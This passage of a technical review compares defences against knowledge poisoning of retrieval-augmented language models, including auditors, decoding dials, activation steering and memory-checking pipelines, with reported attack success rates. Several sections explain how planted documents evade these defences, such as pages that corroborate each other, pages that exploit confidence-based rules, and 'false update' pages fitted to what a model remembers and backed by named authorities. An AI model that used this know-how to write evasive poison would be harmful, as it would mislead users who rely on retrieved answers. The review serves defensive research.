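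2. An auditor, which sees the cards but not the documents, gives each claim a risk score and certifies or rejects it.
3. A gate decides whether the certified claims are enough to answer the question, too few, or in conflict.
4. A synthesizer writes the answer from the certified claims alone, or reports that it can't answer.

The risk score is

$$R = I\,(1 - S)$$

*S* is a claim's support, or the share of claims about the same entity in other documents that agree with it. *I* is the claim's influence, or how much the answer would change without it. The auditor rejects claims that score above 0.65, certifies those at 0.45 or below, and withholds those in between.

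Suppose the extractor reads three genuine pages that date Brackwater Pumps to 1984 and one planted page that dates it to 1991. None of the other three claims supports 1991, so the planted claim's *S* is 0. If removing that claim would change the answer substantially, giving an *I* of 0.8, then *R* is 0.8 × (1 − 0), or 0.80, and the auditor rejects the claim. Each 1984 claim agrees with two of the other three, so its *S* is 2/3. Removing one of them would change little, so let *I* be 0.3. *R* is then 0.3 × (1 − 2/3), or 0.10, and the claim passes.

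Suppose the system finds only one page about the firm, and that page is accurate. No other page supports its claim, and the answer depends entirely on it, so the claim scores about as badly as the planted one did. For a small manufacturer with little coverage, the system will probably refuse to answer.

Across five question sets, Confundo's poison succeeded on 27.5% of questions against a system with no defence, 26.0% against TrustRAG, 14.3% against RobustRAG and 2.1% against Cordon-MAS. TrustRAG had been the best defence in the 13-attack benchmark, so a defence's results against one attack may not predict its results against another.

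Without any poisoning, Cordon-MAS answered only 60% of questions, from 79% on MS MARCO down to 40% on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents. The answers it gave were more often right. For the three sets where Yu and colleagues checked correctness, multiplying the share answered by the share correct gives clean accuracy:

| Question set | Answered | Clean accuracy, Cordon-MAS | Clean accuracy, no defence |
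|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 74% | 64% | 46% |
| Natural Questions | 50% | 39% | 66% |
| MS MARCO | 79% | 64% | 67% |

On Natural Questions, Cordon-MAS lowered accuracy by 27 points while stopping an attack that had succeeded only 8% of the time. On SciFact, where the attack had succeeded 62% of the time, it both protected against the attack and improved accuracy. It costs about 2.8 times as much to run as ordinary RAG and takes 2.2 times as long.

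The 2.1% figure is probably too optimistic. In a second SciFact test with twice as many questions, the attack succeeded 46.9% of the time against the same auditor and 65.3% with no defence. An improved auditor, which also checks whether a claim is plausible given what the model learned in training, lowered the success rate to 26.5%. Yu and colleagues consider the larger test more reliable for SciFact, and attribute the difference to questions with more planted documents that agreed with one another.

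The defence's main weakness is that planted documents can corroborate one another. If an attacker plants three pages that give 1991 and the system finds one genuine page, each false claim has the support of two others and scores as low as the genuine claims did before. When Yu and colleagues planted documents that corroborated one another, 70.3% of the false claims got past the auditor, and in 63.3% of cases they passed every check. Five documents in CorruptRAG's style succeeded on 60% of SciFact questions against the basic auditor, compared with 62% against no defence. The improved auditor cut this to 26% by consulting the model's memory, but that doesn't help with facts the model never learned.

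Two details make it harder to say how much the audit itself achieves. On average, only 42 of 151 retrieved planted documents produced any card, so the extractor dropped most of them before they reached the auditor. The auditor's published prompt also has a slot for "clean reference claims", but Yu and colleagues don't explain where these come from. If they came from documents known to be genuine, a real system wouldn't have them.

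### Is prompted distrust bound to leak?

Yu and colleagues argue that no prompt can do what their architecture does, because a model has to attend to a token to decide whether it is suspicious. Attending to the token mixes its information into the model's internal state, and later layers carry that information forward. An instruction to distrust a passage can therefore weaken the passage's influence but not remove it.

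The first part is correct. The standard attention formula gives every visible token a weight above zero, so an instruction can't exclude a passage from the computation completely.

But a poisoned page can influence a model without changing its answer. If the page lowers the model's odds of answering 1984 from 9:1 to 4:1, the model will still usually answer 1984. Some influence is even useful, since a model can't warn a reader about a false claim it hasn't processed. An attack succeeds only if the influence is large enough to change the answer, and Yu and colleagues don't estimate how large it is. They call their argument informal and didn't measure attention. Their evidence is that two prompts on one model failed to bring the attack success rate to zero, which doesn't show that every prompt on every model must fail.

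The argument also applies to the cards themselves, because the extractor reads the raw documents and the same leak should affect what it writes. The synthesizer attends to those cards, and a card that reads "Brackwater Pumps, founding year, 1991" contains the entire false claim. Turning a document into cards removes commands and persuasive writing, which should help against prompt injection, but knowledge poisoning needs only the false claim.

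In their own experiments, removing the auditor let the attack succeed on 41% of questions on average, compared with 6% for the full system in the same set of tests, even though the synthesizer still never saw a raw document. Most of the protection therefore came from checking the claims. A useful comparison would keep the auditor but let the final model read the raw documents alongside the auditor's verdicts. If attacks still failed, a single model with a good checker might be enough.

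## Dials inside the model

A skeptical prompt helps only if the model acts on it. A developer who runs the model can instead change how it computes its answer. Some controls adjust the probability of each candidate token just before the model picks one. Others change the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next.

### Why one fixed setting fails

The blend that Jiang and colleagues used to vary deference is the simplest dial. At τ = 0 the model answers from memory, and at τ = 1 it uses the passage normally. Most earlier decoding methods set τ above 1, because their designers wanted models to follow documents more closely. Jiang and colleagues tested four of these methods on questions where the model's memory was right and the passage was wrong. Across four models, no method answered more than 3.25% of these questions correctly.

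A low fixed τ would leave the model's own mistakes uncorrected, so Jiang and colleagues set τ separately for each token. Their method, Adaptive Regime Routing, compares the model's highest token probability when the passage is included to its highest when the passage is left out. If the passage makes the model more confident, τ rises above 1, and otherwise it falls below 1. The more the two sets of probabilities differ, the further τ moves from 1, within limits of 0 and 2.

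With false passages, this raised correct answers from between 1% and 5% to between 16% and 33%, so even the best result left two thirds of the answers wrong. When the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong, accuracy fell by two to four points in three models and rose by 15.5 points in Llama3-8B.

The rule also treats confidence as a sign of truth, which an attacker can exploit. Suppose a model answering from memory gives 1984 a probability of 90% as the founding year of Brackwater Pumps and 1991 the other 10%. After reading a clumsy poisoned page, it gives 1991 a probability of 60%. Its top probability is now lower than it was from memory, so τ drops to about 0.79, and the blend narrowly favours 1984. A more persuasive page raises 1991 to 95%. The top probability is then higher than it was from memory, so τ rises to about 1.62. The odds in favour of 1991 become about 460 to 1,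 compared with 19 to 1 without the control.

### CK-PLUG

*Parameters vs. Context* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CK-PLUG, a dial that a developer can set by hand to make a model rely more on its context or more on what it learned in training. CK-PLUG needs no retraining. Baolong Bi also led the earlier work on Context-DPO, which trains models to follow false documents.

CK-PLUG changes only the tokens where it detects a conflict, and it detects conflict from the model's uncertainty. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

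$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and 1 when two candidates are equally likely. Confidence Gain is the entropy without the page minus the entropy with it:

$$CG = H(p_{\text{mem}}) - H(p_{\text{ctx}})$$

A negative value means that the page made the model less certain, which Bi and colleagues take as a sign that it contradicts the model's memory. In their measurements, accurate passages clearly lowered entropy. False ones raised it, though the change was less pronounced in some models. These are the values for the two Brackwater pages:

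| | Probability of 1984 | Probability of 1991 | Entropy | Confidence Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No page | 90% | 10% | 0.47 | |
| Clumsy page | 40% | 60% | 0.97 | −0.50 |
| Persuasive page | 5% | 95% | 0.29 | +0.18 |

At tokens with a negative gain, CK-PLUG replaces the usual probabilities with a blend:

$$\hat p(y) \propto p_{\text{mem}}(y)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{p_{\text{ctx}}(y)}{p_{\text{mem}}(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

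The fraction divides the probability with the page by the probability without it, which isolates what the page added. At α = 1 only memory counts, and at α = 0 only the page's contribution does. At α = 0.5 the memory terms cancel and leave the square root of *p*<sub>ctx</sub>, which ranks the candidates as ordinary RAG does. For the clumsy page, the blend favours 1984 by 9 to 1 at α = 1 and by about 2.7 to 1 at α = 0.75. At α = 0 it favours 1991 by 13.5 to 1.

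With a threshold of zero, CK-PLUG's detector misses the persuasive page because the page's Confidence Gain is positive, so CK-PLUG does not adjust the token, whatever the value of α. Bi and colleagues allow other thresholds, but a higher one would also flag accurate pages, since they too make the model more certain.

They tested the method on Natural Questions passages with a false answer swapped in. These are the shares of responses that contained each answer:

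| Model | False answer, ordinary RAG | α = 0 | α = 1 | Remembered answer, ordinary RAG | α = 0 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 43.3% | 61.6% | 23.2% | 43.8% | 8.6% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.9% | 63.5% | 22.5% | 34.1% | 7.3% | 57.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.2% | 75.8% | 27.9% | 58.6% | 15.8% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.4% | 85.4% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 8.3% | 51.4% |

Turning the dial fully towards memory cut false answers by 40% to 59%, depending on the model. Between 22% and 30% of responses still contained the falsehood, even though every flagged token was chosen from memory alone. The most likely reason is that many of the tokens that determined the answer were not flagged. The calculation from memory also continues from the words the system has already written, so if those words begin a false claim, it can continue the claim.

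When Bi and colleagues dropped the detector and adjusted every token, the output often became incoherent. At α = 1, 87.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's responses contained either the true or the false answer with the detector on, compared with 51.3% with it off.

CK-PLUG can also set α automatically, by dividing the entropy with the page by the sum of the entropies with and without it. With a threshold of zero, a flagged token always has more entropy with the page than without it, so α exceeds 0.5 and CK-PLUG favours the model's memory. For the clumsy page, α would be 0.67, which favours 1984 by about 1.9 to 1. Bi and colleagues tested this mode on ordinary retrieved passages, where it mostly helped a little. Llama-3-8B's score rose from 45.2% to 46.5% on Natural Questions and from 43.1% to 46.7% on HotpotQA, but fell from 86.4% to 86.1% on a fact-checking task.

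### Intent-Guided Decoding

CK-PLUG's dial does not depend on what the user has asked for. Intent-Guided Decoding, from *When Context Misleads*, has two modes, each with its own prompt. The "strict" prompt tells the model to answer from the context alone, while the "truth" prompt warns that the context may be misleading and asks for the factually correct answer.

At each token, the method calculates probabilities in three branches:

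- The user branch is ordinary RAG, with the user's instruction, the question and the documents.
- The context branch tells the model to answer from one short snippet, which a simple word-matching method picks from the documents.
- The memory branch gives the model the question alone. It averages the results of three differently worded prompts, because a single one proved unreliable.

Before writing the final answer, the system drafts short answers from the context and from memory. It outputs the memory draft at once if three conditions hold: the memory prompts largely agree with one another, the memory branch rates its own answer at least three times as likely as the context's, and the user branch doesn't prefer the context's answer. Otherwise, it corrects the user branch token by token:

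$$p_{\text{final}}(y) \propto p_{\text{user}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{ctx}}(y)}{p_{\text{mem}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

A positive λ moves the answer towards the context and a negative λ moves it towards memory. Suppose the false year, 1991, has a probability of 0.7 in the user branch, 0.9 in the context branch and 0.1 in the memory branch, and 1984 has the remaining probability in each. The fraction is then 9 for 1991 and 1/9 for 1984.

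| | 1991 | 1984 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1991 at 70% |
| λ = −0.5 | 0.7 ÷ 3 = 0.233 | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | 1984 at 79% |
| λ = +0.5 | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 | 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.1 | 1991 at 95% |

The system recalculates λ at every token. A conflict gate holds λ at zero while the context and memory branches roughly agree, and opens as they diverge. The direction of the push then depends on a mode prior, which is the starting probability that the context is trustworthy. This prior is 0.9 in strict mode and 0.3 in truth mode. If both branches are equally confident, strict mode pushes towards the context twice as hard as truth mode pushes towards memory. The push weakens if the favoured source looks unreliable, for example because the three memory prompts gave different answers.

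Confidence can still override the prior. In truth mode, λ turns positive if the context branch's confidence score is more than 7/3 times the memory branch's. That is sensible when the model cannot answer from memory and the page is accurate, but it also strengthens a planted falsehood on the same kind of question.

The experiments covered five models and three sets of questions with false contexts. In strict mode, repeating the false context's answer counted as correct, because the user had asked for it. These are averages over the three sets, calculated from the published scores:

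| Model | True answer, no documents | True answer, truth prompt only | With the control | Context's answer, strict prompt only | With the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 70.3% | 17.3% | 65.7% | 81.7% | 86.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.8% | 30.0% | 73.9% | 82.5% | 90.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.6% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 78.4% | 82.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.3% | 13.4% | 42.6% | 79.4% | 81.3% |
| Phi-4 | 61.1% | 32.5% | 56.9% | 81.3% | 84.4% |

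The truth prompt, a kind of skeptical prompt, did little by itself. Adding the control raised accuracy by 23 to 48 points. The study's highlighted gain of 65.4 points comes from one model on one question set. Across all the models, the share of answers repeating the false context fell from 57.9% to 22.5%. This share is the study's closest measure to an attack success rate, although the study did not use a poisoned collection.

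The control lowered scores when the context was accurate. Each model's average over three other question sets was 2.4 to 4.8 points lower in truth mode with the control than with the truth prompt alone. Strengthening the control increased both resistance to false contexts and this loss. Some rival methods, which pick one source for the whole answer, had a worse tradeoff. One of them beat Intent-Guided Decoding on a set of swapped facts with Qwen3-32B, by 77.5% to 71.5%, but scored only 41.8% on a reading test where Intent-Guided Decoding scored 89.8%.

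Each part of the method contributed. For Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on false contexts in truth mode fell from 73.7% to 52.8% without the token correction, and to 54.5% with one memory prompt instead of three. GPT-5 found the right snippet more often than the word-matching snippet picker, but using it made the final answers slightly worse, so finding better snippets did not alone improve the choice between page and memory.

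In strict mode, the control makes the model more likely to repeat a planted falsehood. On one set of swapped facts, it raised how often Qwen2.5-14B gave the false answer from 63% to 81%.

### Steering a large model with two small ones

In *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use two small models to adjust how much a large model relies on its context. They train one small model to follow its context and the other to answer from memory. At each token, the system subtracts the second model's scores from the first's, multiplies the difference by a setting α and adds the result to the large model's scores. A negative α moves the large model towards memory.

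The method moved two models of 70 and 72 billion parameters in both directions. At α = −2, Llama's score for following false contexts fell by 15.9 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and Qwen's fell by 32.8. General knowledge declined slightly; Qwen's average on eight exam subjects fell from 86.5% to 85.0%. However, the push towards memory comes from the small model's memory, and that model has probably memorised fewer facts than the large one it steers.

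This approach also needs less access to the model than most. Companies that sell a closed model may give customers only its output text, in which case only the company can use CK-PLUG or Adaptive Regime Routing. Wang and colleagues steered GPT-3.5-Turbo towards its context using only the probabilities of the top five tokens at each step.

### A knob in one layer

Decoding controls correct the result after the model has finished its calculation for a token. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) instead looked inside the model for the point where it chooses between context and memory. They built a task that pairs each question with a false context and one of two instructions. For example, the context might say that London is the capital of France, and the question might ask for France's capital. The right answer is London if the instruction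 is "only listen to the context" and Paris if it is "ignore the context". They measured pair accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers correctly under both instructions.

They first trained Llama-3.1-8B to do the task well. Then they ran it on pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying the output of the attention components in layers 12 to 16, at the last token of the prompt, was enough to switch the answer. The answer did not appear until around layer 24, so the model seems to select a source before it retrieves the answer from it.

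The activation at a given layer is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Minder and colleagues found a single direction in that space, at layer 16, that carries the choice. If *h* is the activation and *u* is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the control removes whatever *h* contains along *u* and puts in a chosen amount *c*:

$$\tilde h = h - (u\cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

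Setting *c* to 6 makes the model answer from the context, and setting it to −6 makes it answer from memory. Changing *c* leaves everything at right angles to *u* the same. If the method works as intended, that includes both candidate answers.

Steered only by the knob, with the instruction removed from the prompt, the trained model reached a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% when it had the instruction. With the knob at −6, it therefore rejected the false context at least 83% of the time. The same direction worked in the ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had no training on the task and scored 73% with the knob, far better than with instructions. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

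This helps explain why skeptical prompts work unevenly. Versions of Llama that did better on the task had a larger gap between their values along this direction under the two instructions, with a correlation of 0.91. A model that ignores a warning in its prompt may have the mechanism for doubting a page but fail to activate it. Adjusting the value had less effect when the context changed only a step in the reasoning, as when a model has to work out (5 + 1)/2 after reading that 5 + 1 is 8.

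Earlier attempts to control whether a model answers from its context or its memory targeted attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Some heads seemed to promote the context's answer and others the remembered one. But *Memory vs. Context?* cites later work in which heads swapped roles after a slight change in how strongly the context conflicted with memory. An attacker can make such a change by rewording the page, so switching off one head is a poor defence.

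### Copying is easier to induce than recall

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, found that a model is easier to turn one way than the other. They compared a model's activations on two kinds of sentence containing the same false answer. One kind stated the false claim about the subject, and the other mentioned the false answer while discussing something else. They took the difference between the average activations as a vector and added it to the model's activations at various strengths, layers and tokens.

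| | From copying to recall | From recall to copying |
|---|---|---|
| Context at the start | States the false answer with authority | Mentions the false answer vaguely |
| Working strength | 30 | 3 |
| Tokens where it works | Only those of the false answer in the context | The subject, the false answer or the last token |
| Damage to fluency | Sharp | Slight |
| Best success on PopQA, Gemma2-2B | 66% | 34% |
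| Best success on PopQA, OLMo-2 1B | 25% | 15% |

Making the model copy the false answer took a tenth of the strength needed to make it recall the true one, and it worked almost anywhere in the prompt. Recall required a push at exactly the tokens that stated the false answer, to disrupt the model's attention to it. A push at the last token reduced copying but didn't bring back the true answer. The successful push also sharply raised perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is, which suggests less natural output. At a strength of 100, the text broke down whether the push was toward copying or recall.

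For a defender, where to steer the activations matters more than how strongly. To steer them at the tokens that state the false answer, a system has to know which words in the retrieved pages are false, and if it knew that, it could delete them. It could steer at every candidate answer in every page, but that would also suppress the accurate pages. The attacker doesn't need access to the activations, because an authoritative sentence is enough to make the model start copying.

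However, "easier" has a limited meaning here. Recall succeeded more often than copying at the best settings, as the last two rows show. The two tests also started from different contexts, so they were not equally hard. The prompt told the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there, so restoring recall meant overcoming that instruction. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may have shaped the result. A truth-seeking prompt might make recall easier to restore.

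The models were also small, with one or two billion parameters, and results from larger ones point the other way. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, compared several dials on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their own control adds a single vector in one layer, at the last token of the prompt, where Farahani and colleagues had failed to restore recall. These are the shares of responses that gave only the remembered answer on passages with swapped facts:

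| Control, set towards memory | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 46.5% | 32.8% | 42.2% |
| Minder and colleagues' knob | 53.5% | 50.8% | 58.6% | 52.1% |
| Proxy models | 52.4% | 51.7% | 66.3% | 54.3% |
| CK-PLUG | 54.5% | 52.9% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| Lou and colleagues' vector | 56.8% | 54.6% | 80.9% | 59.0% |

In three of the four models, Lou and colleagues' vector produced a larger gain towards memory than towards the context. Gemma gained 48.1 points towards memory and 12.8 towards the context. Only Qwen3-8B moved more easily towards the context. The last token is therefore not always too late to intervene, and the asymmetry may depend on the model, the prompt or how researchers build the vector. These scores don't measure fluency, so they don't show whether recall came with the same loss of fluency in the larger models.

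The vector also remained effective as the number of false contexts rose from one to eight. Llama's rate of giving the remembered answer fell from 33.7% to 17.1% without steering, but only from 56.8% to 47.9% with it. This is encouraging for systems where an attacker plants several pages, though the steered model still answers wrongly about half the time, which is too often to be safe.

### Swapped facts and missing memories

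Most of these experiments used passages in which researchers had replaced one name or date with another. The result can be crude, as in a CK-PLUG test passage that puts the capital of the Habsburg Empire in Montreal. Real attackers can write a page that counters the answer the model would likely give without it. The page in *DenialRAG* (2026), like CorruptRAG's documents, names the correct answer and gives a reason to dismiss it.

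Decoding controls have one advantage against poisoned pages. Their calculation from memory never includes the page, so the page's wording can't directly affect it. The weak point is the rule that decides when to use memory. Adaptive Regime Routing and CK-PLUG both give a page more influence when it makes the model more certain, and a good poisoned page makes the model certain of a false answer. Intent-Guided Decoding is less exposed because its truth mode starts by treating the page as unreliable and directly measures how much the page and memory disagree.

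There is some evidence that Intent-Guided Decoding can handle false context that does more than swap a name. One of its test sets, ConflictBank, supports each false claim with misleading evidence written by a language model. With this context, every model lost many answers it could give without documents, and the method recovered 69% to 91% of that loss. But nobody wrote those passages to defeat the method, and each test supplied the context directly instead of retrieving it from a poisoned collection. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* describes a rare example of a change to the model's computation designed for real poisoning attacks. The change restricts which parts of the input the model can connect with one another, and doesn't make the model rely more on its memory.

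Making a model rely more on its memory also helps only where that memory is right. On false contexts, all five models scored lower on average with Intent-Guided Decoding than they did with no documents. Models are also most likely to follow false contexts on facts they know poorly. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a Llama model followed a conflicting context 84.6% of the time on facts it was least certain of and 53.8% of the time on those it was most certain of.

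Suppose a model has never learned when Brackwater Pumps began, and its three memory prompts return 1979, 1984 and 1990. Intent-Guided Decoding won't output a memory answer outright, because the three disagree, and it cuts any push towards memory to 55% of its normal strength. Both limits make sense, since a stronger push towards memory would only replace the attacker's year with a guess.

In *When Context Misleads*, the five models answered 33% to 39% of one set of real search questions correctly from memory and 61% to 75% with accurate passages, so setting a dial firmly to memory would lose many correct answers when the passages are accurate. The best setting depends on how often the retrieved pages are false, which can't be determined from the model's probabilities or activations.

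## Checking documents against memory, and poison written to pass the check

The controls in the last section use probabilities to weigh the model's memory against its context. A system can also prompt the model to write down what it remembers and compare that with the documents before it answers. This needs only prompts, so it also works with closed models, and it leaves a written record that a developer can inspect. But an attacker who expects the comparison can write a document designed to pass it.

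### Three ways to settle a conflict

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, treated the model's memory as one more source. Their system, AstuteRAG, has three steps:

1. The model writes a short passage from memory that answers the question, or states that it doesn't know.
2. The system adds this passage to the retrieved ones and labels each as memory or retrieved. The model groups the passages that agree, separates those that conflict and drops the irrelevant ones.
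3. The model proposes an answer for each group, rates its confidence in each and picks the best supported.

In one example, the question was who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's answer from memory was Zachary Levi, but four retrieved passages supported Jason Lee. The model rated Lee at 95% and Levi at 25%, and correctly answered Lee.

Wang, Wan and colleagues also measured how often such conflicts occur, using 1,042 questions with ordinary Google results. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, memory and documents conflicted on 19.2% of questions. Memory was right in 47.4% of those cases and the documents in 52.6%, so always trusting one side would be little better than choosing at random. AstuteRAG picked the right side about 80% of the time. That should raise overall accuracy by about 5 points (0.192 × (0.80 − 0.526)), and it rose from 55.5% to 61.7%, at less than 5% extra cost. However,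 the test did not include documents written to beat the check.

*FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) also has the model write down its memory, but uses it to find the relevant parts of the retrieved text. The model lists the knowledge needed to answer the question, writes a background passage and extracts separate facts from it. The system then cuts the retrieved text into small chunks and picks the five most similar to those facts. The model answers from these chunks and goes back to the full text if they aren't enough.

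FaithfulRAG's main tests count a false answer as correct if the passage supports it. On passages from SQuAD, a reading test, with swapped facts, FaithfulRAG raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 69.5% to 86.3%. In one worked example, from FaithEval, a meteorite strike makes a planet spin faster. This would actually shorten the planet's day, but in the invented passage it strengthens the planet's gravity. The model wrote down correct physics from memory, reported no conflicting information in its last step, and answered that gravity would grow stronger.

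Ordinary step-by-step reasoning scored 17.1 points lower than the full system. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's growing distrust of the altered passages. They treat this distrust as a fault, but someone worried about planted pages would want to keep it.

The third system, MADAM-RAG, gives memory no formal role. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) assign each document to a separate copy of the model, called an agent, which answers from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, weighs the answers and writes a summary with its reasons. The agents read the summary and may change their answers, for up to three rounds.

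MADAM-RAG's debate is meant to keep several answers when more than one is right. If someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, it should keep 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor of the same name, and reject 1998, which comes from an altered document. AstuteRAG does badly on such ambiguous questions because it looks for a single answer. On these questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 15% with AstuteRAG, 51.5% with ordinary RAG and 63% with MADAM-RAG.

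| System | Role of memory | If a page contradicts memory |
|---|---|---|
| AstuteRAG | One source among several | Picks the better-supported answer |
| FaithfulRAG | A guide to the relevant parts of the context | Usually follows the page |
| MADAM-RAG | None, though agents may still draw on it | Debates the documents' answers and may keep more than one |

### One planted document against all three

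In *PURPOSE*, Wang and colleagues ran all three systems against the same attacks. They used five models and 100 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, with one planted document per question and five retrieved passages. These are the results for GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions when the planted document simply asserts the false answer, as PoisonedRAG's documents do. The attack success rate (ASR) includes hedged answers that treat the false claim as plausible:

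| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 77% | 49% | 52% |
| FaithfulRAG | 66% | 44% | 51% |
| AstuteRAG | 89% | 89% | 9% |
| MADAM-RAG | 36% | 45% | 10% |

AstuteRAG stopped most attacks and also improved clean accuracy, presumably because GPT-5.2 remembered answers that the retrieved passages lacked. FaithfulRAG gave almost no protection.

MADAM-RAG's low ASR is less impressive than it looks because, under attack, 47% of its outputs supported neither answer. In these cases the system either declined to answer or went off topic. Of the 53 in every 100 outputs that did support an answer, 10 endorsed the false claim or treated it as plausible, which is 19%. That is still well below the 52% for ordinary RAG, which always gave one answer or the other.

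*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) found the same problem in a separate test. MADAM-RAG's accuracy without poisoning was 56.6%, compared with about 92% for three other designs, and it gave no answer to 41.4% of questions. The attack succeeded on 45.5% of the questions that MADAM-RAG answered correctly without poisoning. The rate was 43.8% for an agentic system, in which the model manages its own searches, and more than 80% for ordinary RAG.

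The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the model. With Llama-3.3-70B, MADAM-RAG's clean accuracy on Natural Questions was 74%, the same as without a check. In a later run, the PURPOSE study found that Gemini-3-Flash often reached its output limit during the debate and left answers incomplete. The study doesn't explain GPT-5.2's low score, which may have a similar cause.

The comparison between FaithfulRAG and AstuteRAG is more useful, because both start by having the model write down what it remembers. The gap between FaithfulRAG's attack success rate (ASR) of 51% and AstuteRAG's 9% suggests that consulting memory gives little protection unless the system can choose memory over the documents. The other four models showed the same pattern on Natural Questions, with ASRs of 3% to 11% for AstuteRAG, 41% to 60% for FaithfulRAG and 50% to 71% without a check. These results are some of the best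 evidence that deference to context makes a whole system easier to poison.

This comparison isn't a clean test of deference, though, because the two systems differ in other ways. AstuteRAG groups passages that agree, so accurate retrieved passages may help it as much as memory does. FaithfulRAG breaks the context into fragments, which may have caused its drop in clean accuracy from 77% to 66%. The questions also favor a system that relies on memory, because most concern well-documented facts. A cleaner experiment would use one system and change only its instruction about which source to follow when memory and context conflict.

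### Why a false update passes

An ordinary planted page contradicts something the model remembers. PURPOSE, the attack the study is named after, instead presents the false answer as the result of a recent event.

Suppose a model has learned that Ana Ruiz is chief executive of Brackwater Pumps. A page that simply names Tom Hale as chief executive contradicts that memory, but a page saying that Ruiz has retired and Hale has succeeded her does not, because it is consistent with her having held the post. The attacker writes such a page by fitting the story to what a public model has learned about the subject.

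Wang and colleagues state the aim as three conditions. Let *F* be the facts the model is likely to remember, *e* the invented event, *y*\* the true answer and *ỹ* the false one:

$$F\cup\{e\}\not\models\bot, \qquad F\cup\{e\}\models\tilde y, \qquad e\models\neg y^*$$

The invented event must be consistent with the facts the model remembers, lead to the false answer when combined with them, and rule out the true answer by itself. The true answer is usually among the remembered facts, so the event can meet the first and third conditions only if those facts apply up to some date. For example, an invented retirement contradicts "Ruiz is chief executive today" but not "Ruiz became chief executive in 2015". A model's memory stops when its training ends, so it can support at most the second statement.

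A founding year is different, because no event in 2026 can change when a firm began. An attacker can only claim that new research has corrected the date. This claim contradicts the model's memory but also gives a reason why the memory would be wrong.

The attack also works on questions with fixed answers. Against AstuteRAG, averaged over the five models, it succeeded on 34% of the Natural Questions items whose answers change over time, 39% of those that new evidence could revise, and 40% of those with fixed answers. The groups contain only 18 to 43 questions, so the differences mean little. In HotpotQA and MS MARCO, questions with fixed answers were harder to attack than the others, but the attack still succeeded on 39% and 21% of them. Checking whether the reported event could change the answer at all might catch some of these attacks.

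The models differed enormously in how well AstuteRAG protected them. These are the results on Natural Questions for the plain false assertion and for the false update. The strict rates leave out hedged answers:

| Model with AstuteRAG | Plain assertion, strict | False update, strict | Plain assertion, inclusive | False update, inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8% | 71% | 8% | 71% |
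| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11% | 58% | 11% | 61% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 5% | 25% | 5% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 3% | 15% | 3% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 11% |

With Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy fell from 90% on clean documents to 27% under attack. GPT-5.2's accuracy barely changed, but without a check the same attack succeeded against it 69% of the time, so the model doesn't resist updates by default. It seems to need AstuteRAG's procedure to use its stored knowledge, and it seems to follow that procedure better than the other models do.

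GPT-5.2 with AstuteRAG isn't safe in general either. On HotpotQA, PURPOSE's documents succeeded 23% of the time, and the reworded version of CorruptRAG, which describes the true answer as outdated, succeeded 49%. The comparison isn't exact, because each attack used its own false answers and some may have been easier to believe.

Averages over all five models and three question sets, calculated from the published scores, show how the systems compare more broadly:

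| System | Clean accuracy | ASR, plain assertion | ASR, false update |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 77% | 50% | 76% |
| FaithfulRAG | 74% | 49% | 79% |
| AstuteRAG | 89% | 9% | 38% |
| MADAM-RAG | 59% | 17% | 33% |

False updates weakened AstuteRAG's check, but it still halved their success rate and made the system more accurate on clean documents. With FaithfulRAG, false updates succeeded slightly more often than with no check.

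### Is the missing contradiction really what does the work?

Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 rate how strongly each planted document conflicted with the remembered facts, from 0 for no conflict to 3 for direct conflict. On Natural Questions, PURPOSE's documents averaged 1.15 and PoisonedRAG's 2.70. PURPOSE's documents also supported the false answer more consistently, so the lower conflict didn't come from weakening the claim. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 had also written PURPOSE's documents and may have given them lower conflict scores because the reasoning was its own.

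A second experiment built the attack up in stages and tested each against AstuteRAG, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the target:

| Planted document | ASR |
|---|---|
| False answer alone | 19% |
| With an invented event | 34% |
| With the event fitted to remembered facts | 34% |
| With fuller writing and unnamed authorities | 54% |
| With named authorities | 61% |

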